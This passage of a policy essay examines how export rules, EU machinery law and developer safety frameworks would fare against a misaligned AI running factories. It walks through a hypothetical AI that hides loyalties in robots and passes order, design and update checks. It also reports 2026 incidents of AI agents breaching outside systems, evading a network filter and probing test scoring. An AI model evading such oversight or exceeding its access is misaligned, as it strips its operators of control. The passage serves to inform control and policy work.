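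These exceptions suggest that restricting robots would be hard once factories depended on them. The application process also mainly covers who makes a robot and where, so a company could meet every requirement and then hand control of the robot to a poorly tested AI.

The FCC will allow qualifying software updates for authorised robot models until at least 1 January 2029 so that manufacturers can fix security flaws in robots that people already own. But an update is also one of the best ways to take over many robots at once. Forbidding updates and allowing them freely are both unsafe, which is a good argument for RAND's proposal to control how updates reach the robots.

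#### Bills and possible tariffs

Congress may restrict which robots the government buys. The House of Representatives passed its 2027 defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* reports that section 163 would forbid the military to buy, lease or operate humanoid robots linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The full Senate still hadn't passed its own version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft. Two senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, have also planned a bill to stop the whole federal government from buying or operating Chinese humanoids, according to Newsbeast's *«Φρένο»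 από την αμερικανική Γερουσία στα κινεζικά ρομπότ*.

Tariffs could eventually affect the equipment that the FCC left out. On 28 October, President Trump signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation that declares such imports a threat to national security. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*, the investigation behind it also covered machine tools, laser cutters and industrial ovens. The proclamation orders trade talks but imposes no tariffs or quotas. Officials must report on the talks by about 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026).

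A tariff would make machines more expensive without limiting what anyone could do with them. If it worked as intended, the United States would also have more robot factories. That would reduce the risk of Chinese sabotage, but it could give a misaligned American AI more industry to use.

### Machinery rules in the EU

European rules deal more with how machines behave. The EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must still keep to the task and space its manufacturer defined. Manufacturers must also provide for a log of later versions of the safety software, which authorities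 can ask to see for five years.

These requirements would be useful against an outside hacker or a robot arm that learned a dangerous movement, but less so against a factory's own AI, which isn't a third party. They are meant to prevent accidents, and a factory could make weapons for a hostile AI without endangering anyone on the factory floor.

The EU's AI Act would have added stricter duties for AI that performs safety functions in machinery, such as data and quality management requirements. But in 2026 the EU took machinery out of the part of the Act that imposes those duties directly. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, explains that the European Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. It illustrates the risk with a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to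 recognise a person. Supporters of the change wanted to avoid two overlapping sets of rules, but manufacturers may have no equivalent AI rules to follow for up to two years.

Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in products until 2 August 2028. The delay would matter less if the AI Act's other rules were already in force for physical products.

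### What AI developers have promised

An AI developer could also test a model before anyone connects it to a factory. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models must assess major risks, including loss of control. When they look for risks, they should consider whether a model can control physical systems, among other capabilities. The code sets no limit on that ability and doesn't require a person to approve what a model does with a machine.

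Developers' own safety frameworks tend to deal with physical control indirectly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but has no separate category for robots or factories. Google DeepMind makes AI models for robots, but the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework had no separate threshold for them either. A model that could hack industrial machinery would probably cross a cybersecurity threshold, but one that was merely very good at running factories might not cross any, even though it could gain just as much physical power if companies used it to run them.

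OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported, so its categories may change.

### A factory run by AI agents

An example shows where the controls would apply. Suppose an American company makes warehouse robots in a factory run by AI agents. One agent takes orders, another designs products, a third programs the machines and a fourth arranges deliveries. A few technicians keep the line working. All the agents use the same AI model, which is misaligned. It plans to fill an order for 2,000 robots with ones that will secretly obey it after delivery.

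The first chance to stop the plan is when the order is placed. Customer screening would catch an invented buyer, and requiring two people to approve unusual orders might catch a suspicious one. But neither check would find a problem if the AI used a real warehouse company's legitimate order for a standard product.

Software could then compare the design file with a list of prohibited products. Photocopiers already block copying of many banknotes by detecting a known pattern printed on them. A robot with a hidden loyalty has no such pattern and may look exactly like the approved model. Least functionality, the principle that a system should have only the capabilities it needs, would work better at this stage. A reviewer might ask why a robot that moves boxes needs such a powerful computer or a second radio, and have them removed. The review would miss a hidden loyalty that required no extra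 parts.

Next, the controllers direct the movements of the factory's machines. Limits on speed and force would protect the technicians, as would the EU's rules in a European factory. Neither would affect the plan, because a robot arm makes the same welds regardless of whom the finished robot will obey. RAND's proposed ban on controllers written by AGI might apply to the agent that programs the machines. But if regulators enforced it strictly, the company would lose much of the benefit of using agents, so it would have a strong incentive to argue that its model wasn't AGI.

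The AI might also send out robots without the hidden loyalty and add it later through the company's next official update. Inspectors could take all 2,000 robots apart on delivery and find nothing, and RAND's charging stations would install the update because it came from the authorised source. An outside laboratory could test each update first, and the company could install it on ten robots before the other 1,990. These tests would catch code that caused problems immediately, but probably not code that worked normally until a particular date.

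Once the robots are ready to ship, the remaining checks are mostly about paperwork. Deliveries within the United States wouldn't need an export licence, and deliveries abroad might not either, because these are ordinary robots. The FCC's restriction on foreign production wouldn't apply to an American factory that bought enough of its parts domestically. A customs officer who opened a crate would find that its contents matched the form.

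The controls would work much better against somebody else's AI trying to break into the factory. It would have to get past the rules on signals and updates, and the company's own agents might notice that something had changed.

Several imperfect checks could be effective together if they failed independently. If each of five checks stopped four out of five bad orders, about one in 3,000 would get past them all. But if the company used its misaligned model for every check, all of them could fail at once. Factories with different owners could also fail at once if they shared a model.

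The AI could avoid the checks on customers and shipments by keeping the robots, since a factory that builds robots for its own expansion has no outside buyer and ships nothing across a border. Trade controls could still restrict imported parts, but the factory would need fewer of these as it made a larger share of its parts itself.

### Whether access limits hold against capable agents

Many of these controls depend on an AI staying within the systems it has permission to use, but in 2026 several AI agents used systems they did not have permission to use.

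In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

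The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A car plant that finished a vehicle every minute could make about 10,000 in those seven days. If an AI redirected a factory and the owner took a week to notice, the first products might already be in use.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that had begun in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had set up the tests incorrectly. In September, an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

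These incidents are strong evidence that even expert companies with strong reasons to be careful can misjudge how well they have isolated their agents. An ordinary manufacturer would probably do worse. The incidents are weaker evidence that an agent would attack anything while running a factory, because in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases people had given the agents hacking tasks.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is more relevant to that concern. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through a supplier, as the malicious update does in the warehouse robot example. But the attacks were simulated, and the testers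 had switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, so the figures don't show how often the public version would do the same.

Reuters later reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. This is encouraging evidence that testing can catch the problem before release, but testing helps only if the company acts on the results.

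#### Tests on industrial control systems

Factory equipment may be harder for an AI to take over than an office network, because each plant has its own mix of old and unusual machines. The AI Security Institute tested this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), using a simulated industrial control system that took seven steps to attack. The best models averaged fewer than two steps, and no attempt got past the third.

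Those results were reassuring in early 2026, but they are a poor guide to what newer models can do, because the models in the study had all come out by February. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra in the highest risk category for cybersecurity under its own framework. Factories also replace equipment slowly, so many will still run old control systems when the next generation of models arrives.

Disconnecting the machines from the internet would help, but Stuxnet reached centrifuges in Iran that reportedly had no internet connection. In an AI-run factory, the machines the AI is supposed to direct must stay connected to it, so the owner can only separate them from the machines the AI doesn't need.

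#### Limits that don't depend on software

The most dependable limits are ones an AI can't change by sending a command. An update could remove a software limit on how much a robot lifts, but it can't make the robot lift 50 kilograms if its motor is too weak. People could also keep control of the factory's power supply or its deliveries of materials, using switches and locks that aren't connected to the AI's network.

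A shutdown switch would be useful only if somebody was prepared to use it, and the operator of a factory that makes medicines might hesitate for days over an ambiguous warning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that rehearses decisions of this kind. Participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers and recommended a response. Officials can learn from exercises which powers and information they would lack, but not whether a real switch would work.

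A shutdown switch could be dangerous if the wrong person controlled it. On the day it restricted foreign robots, the FCC also restricted foreign-made power inverters, partly because foreign firms might be able to turn them off remotely. RAND's safe-shutdown receivers would deliberately create a similar ability, so giving each site its own switch would be safer.

Access limits also don't help if an AI has permission to do too much. An owner could reduce that problem by letting an agent run the existing machines but requiring people outside the company to approve any expansion. This would take fairly little work while growth was slow. A factory that doubled in size every year might receive thousands of orders a year but need to buy or build new production lines only a few times. The reviewers could visit the site and count the machines without having to understand the AI's code. They would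 have much less time if factories began to double every few weeks, and they would miss an AI that expanded by taking over existing factories.
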